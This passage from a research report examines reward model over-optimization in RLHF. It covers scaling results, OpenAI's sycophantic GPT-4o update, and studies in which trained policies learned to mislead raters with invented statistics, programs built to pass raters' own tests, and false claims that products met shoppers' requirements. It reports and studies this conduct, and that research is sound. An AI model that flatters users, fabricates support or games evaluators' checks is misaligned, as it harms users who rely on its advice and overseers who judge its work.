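Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that its predictions remained accurate up to n = 60,000. They attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, a reward model might learn to favor length and keep rewarding it beyond the point where it helps.

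Larger reward models declined more slowly. More data generally helped, but models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for one that can.

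A policy can over-optimize even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic curve fit about as well, so the score's rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

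### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and can move the policy by a divergence of at most K. The gain in quality is then no more than

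σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data say nothing about the rest, and even the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only so far above average.

The logarithm makes the limit rise very slowly. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations, and 3 million allow 5.6. The theory also suggests raising K in line with the logarithm of M, so for best-of-n, the number of answers worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

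To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The prediction's advantage was clearer for the larger models. Growth stayed slow when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

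These are best-case gains, because the researchers used the gold model to find the number of candidates that gave the highest quality. A developer without a gold model would have to find it by asking people. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and fully trained policies to future work.

### Whether more accurate reward models train better policies

Frick and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better policies, using nine popular reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model selected preferred and rejected answers from each set of 16. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the chatbot on each reward model's choices, using a direct alignment method, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. The table gives the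 results for four of the nine, along with the original chatbot.

| Reward model | Matches earlier human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| None (original chatbot) | | 1178 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy's lead of 38 points over the original chatbot means visitors would prefer its answers about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models clearly improved the chatbot, and four others left it with a slightly lower score, though within the margin of error.

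Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how well the trained policies did, and the correlation between the benchmark and the policies' performance reached 0.77. With nine models, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.95. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no predictive value. The Skywork model's ranking had nearly matched the voters', but the policy trained on its choices was no better than the original. Training depends on choosing between individual answers from one policy, so errors that cancel out in a ranking can still harm the trained policy.

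Among these leading models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' success, so choosing a higher-scoring model tended to produce a worse policy. Malik and colleagues tested its successor, *RewardBench 2*, by having 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their *RewardBench 2* scores. That is a strong correlation, but the set included many weak reward models, which are easy to tell from good ones.

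The relationship nearly disappeared when Malik and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. They used 17 reward models and a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* produced similarly good policies, with averages around 60, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models and had similar training prompts. Without that match, results dropped sharply, and some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. The team reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide any decline after the peak.

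Pairwise tests may be too easy. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on both pairs and sets, where the model must rank one good answer above every one of several worse ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs but only 62.7% of the helpfulness sets. As with *RewardBench 2*, much of the drop comes from the extra candidates, since independent errors alone would lower the figure to 61% with two worse answers. Still, Zhou and colleagues report that the harder test was a better guide to how well reward models select answers on other benchmarks. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and it agreed with people on about three-quarters of the helpfulness pairs they checked.

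Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run, using either human or artificial preference labels. The resulting policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels didn't agree closely. Simulated walking differs greatly from writing advice, but the result fits the others. Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among good ones, so a developer has to train the policy and have people judge it.

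### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Over-optimization can also affect models that the public uses. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains on several reward signals at once and had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the cause.

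The case shows a policy moving toward a feature that raises human approval, but it is not a clean example of a Bradley-Terry reward model failing, because thumbs ratings are not pairwise comparisons. A user rates a single answer without seeing an alternative, and ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

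### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The usual defense is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues replaced the score r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − c × ln(new probability of y / original probability of y),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the policy from writing only one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

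The penalty works badly against rare, severe errors. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 scored 10 despite a quality of −2. With c = 1, a policy that maximized the penalized score would write such answers 89% of the time. The best setting, about c = 2.5, reduces them to 4% of answers. But it also limits the average gain in quality to 0.29, compared with 1.41 from keeping the highest-scoring of 100 answers. The developer couldn't find that setting from the scores alone, because they don't show which answers are overrated.

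Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence, it let the policy reach a higher score from the smaller reward model but didn't improve the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. With either method, someone has to decide how much divergence to allow, and divergence is a crude guide because the amount a policy changes doesn't show how much better or worse it has become.

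Combining several reward models reduces the errors that they don't share. In the best-of-16 example, if half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging the scores of five models raises the quality of the chosen answer from 1.25 to 1.40. Adding more models can't raise it above 1.44, because an answer that every model overrates can still win. A perfect judge would reach 1.77. Aouad and colleagues cite research on such ensembles, including a paper with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title.

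New labels address the problem more directly because they are collected on answers the current policy writes. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies on new comparisons roughly every week. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies, and the new data contained more high-quality answers, which the earlier data had lacked. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, training a reward model on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised the score substantially.

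Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting labels in rounds. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Going from one stage to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they hadn't tested. Under this estimate, new rounds also don't reduce the ordinary noise that halved the gain in the best-of-16 example.

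Optimization makes rare errors easier to find. Among 1,000 random pairs, about two would include one of the answers that wrongly score 10, but once a policy writes such answers 89% of the time, almost every pair would. People have to keep comparing answers as the policy changes, because each round of training produces answers that nobody has compared before. New comparisons will correct the reward model only if the raters can tell that those answers are bad.

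## When raters approve of bad outcomes

A rater compares two texts in a few minutes and never learns what happened to anyone who acted on them. If she can't check a claim, she has to judge it by how plausible it looks, and a reward model that predicts her choices perfectly will reproduce her mistakes.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. A definite answer is worth 1 to the user if it is right and −5 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" is worth 0, so a definite answer is better only if it has more than an 83% chance of being right. Raters who accept these payoffs read a fluent, definite answer and estimate that it has a 90% chance of being right. That would make it worth 0.4 on average, so they all choose it over "I don't know". Its actual chance of being right is 60%, which makes it worth −1.4 on average.

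These raters always agree with each other, and a reward model could predict their choices with 100% accuracy. They have the payoffs right, but their prediction is wrong. No agreement rate can reveal this mistake, because agreement rates are calculated without the real 60%.

Training can then raise a policy's score in two ways: by making its answers right more often, or by making them look right more often. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference mathematically. In the economists' notation, with x as the action a user takes after reading the text, a rater who judges the text immediately estimates

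∫ u(x, θ) dB(θ | text),

where B is what she believes after reading it. Someone who judges by outcomes estimates

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ),

where the text cannot influence the probabilities F. The payoffs are the same in both formulas, but in the first one the policy helps to write the beliefs by which the rater judges it.

### Dead links and the Electoral College

Raters can miss even errors that are easy to check. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links, although they could have checked the links by clicking on them. Bai and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and they hadn't expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

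On the separate honesty test, the reward model trained on these choices made its worst error on a question about how US presidential elections work. The intended answer admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The reward model strongly preferred the other answer, which claims to have done that search and found an explanation on a government website. Much of the explanation is right, including that 48 states give all their electors to the winner. But it puts the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. It also leaves out the two electors each state gets for its senators.

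The reward model had trained only on answers from language models, but Anthropic researchers wrote the misleading answer, so unfamiliar text may partly explain the error. The preference also has some justification, since a reader who wants only the general idea would learn more from the faulty explanation than from a refusal. The invented search is harder to defend because it gives the reader a reason not to check the numbers.

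Newer reward models also score a plain wrong answer above a hedged one, although they may contain the information needed to do better. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that represented hedging from five models. Each model then scored plain answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it had ranked incorrectly, a difference that the original bias toward confidence had masked.

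### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training a policy for approval. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.
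- **Programming.** The policy wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

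| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of figures covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it failed. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the policies were barely more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

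The programmers put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were more tangled, so the programmers had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program from the trained policy passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test its evaluator wrote. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the trained policy supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and quotations.

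The programming reward did well by this report's main measure of success. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). But those verdicts correlated with correctness at only 0.49, and the policy trained on the reward learned to fool the evaluators.

How much this shows about ordinary training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases, so the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

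Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Arena votes, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or the human study, so we don't know whether people would also accept more of the improved policy's wrong answers. The fault was less severe in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

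A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention it. The critics are probably right that the experiment exaggerates what happens when the judge has the relevant facts. It is better evidence of what happens when the judge lacks them, as people rating medical or legal advice usually do.

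### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested whether people rate a chatbot differently once they know how its advice turned out. The chatbot helped shoppers choose among three products whose features only it could see. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and have to ask which ones had it. The researchers measured the value of each decision as follows:

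- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1.
- Buying one that did scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when a suitable one cost $300 scored 0.75.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model, using a larger Llama model in place of human raters. For one version, the larger model compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, they first showed it a simulation of what the shopper bought and whether the product met the requirement, a method they call hindsight simulation. Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots, half using each version, and rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

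| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, with a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of about 0.14. Yet one chatbot was useful, and the other left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For the worse chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision. That chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. More immediate ratings would not have corrected this, because the raters believed the claims.

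Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight 0.50.

Hindsight works especially well here because the outcome is a single fact that a buyer discovers at once. Most advice takes longer to prove good or bad. A simulated outcome is also only as accurate as the model that produces it. Liang and colleagues argue that a policy has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome, since the simulator isn't given what the policy wrote. That removes the reward for deceiving the judge, but a policy could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. In the human test, people who bought nothing got no new information, so they couldn't tell whether they had missed a good product, which is one of the obstacles Goldfarb named.

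### Advice that makes people feel right

Sometimes the text changes what people do as well as how they rate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattering advice about personal conflicts in two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and added a third in the 2026 version, published in *Science*. In all three, they randomly assigned people to advice that endorsed their behavior or advice that didn't. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be their fault. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the effect of flattering advice compared with the alternative.

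| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, advice labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People rated the quality of the flattering advice about 9% higher in both of the 2025 experiments. They also trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again. Neither the style of the advice nor the label significantly changed its effect on their judgment, so telling users that a machine wrote the advice is unlikely to protect them. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain that effect.

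The effect on behavior is less certain, because Cheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to apologize or change but didn't check whether they did. It is also hard to tell which advice was better. For the imagined conflicts, the standard came from Reddit users, who had read one side of the story and didn't know how it ended. For the real conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

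The ratings also don't show how often raters would choose flattery in a pairwise comparison, since each person saw only one kind of advice. When Bharadwaj's team showed people both versions of an answer, people chose the sycophantic one only about half the time. Seeing the alternative may make flattery easier to notice. If so, pairwise comparisons would be safer training data than the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI blamed for its sycophantic update.

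### What better-informed judges can do

People often judge payoffs without seeing the consequences. A bank manager who estimates the cost of refusing a good customer, for example, rarely learns what refused customers did next. A reward model with the same limitation may be no worse than the manager it replaces, but a policy trained on its scores can learn to exploit its errors on a much larger scale than fraudulent customers can exploit the manager's. The reward model also repeats a mistake until someone retrains it, whereas the manager can learn from a complaint.

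Expertise and tools reduce raters' errors but don't eliminate them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers who could run the code still accepted almost half of the trained policy's wrong programs. They typically wrote three to five tests in the time they had, while the official test sets average 34 tests. Researchers have tried to help raters by splitting up tasks, generating tests, or having AI models write critiques or debate each other. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most of this work hadn't tested whether such help lets raters catch subtle, misleading errors.

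More recent experiments suggest that giving judges the missing information can make a large difference. In the 2025 shopping study, one fact about the purchase was enough for judges to distinguish two chatbots that people had rated the same. Supplying the full passage made a similar difference in the 2026 rerun of the reading task, although the judge there was a reward model and the policy received the passage too. In both cases, researchers could supply the missing information because it already existed. A rater assessing a new medical treatment can't be given the result, because it isn't known yet.

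When developers can verify outcomes, they can train on those outcomes instead of on rater approval. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness. These policies gave more correct answers than the policies trained for approval, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This kind of training requires an answer key or a thorough set of tests for every training example. Measuring how often ordinary raters accept wrong answers takes much less work. A developer can estimate this share to within about five percentage points by having experts check answers, without a time limit, until they have found 400 wrong ones. Collecting tens of thousands more ordinary comparisons would not help to estimate it.

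For personal advice, a developer could ask people weeks later how their conflict turned out. No individual could say how it would have gone with different advice, but if the advice were assigned at random, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, comparing the groups' average outcomes would show which advice was better overall.
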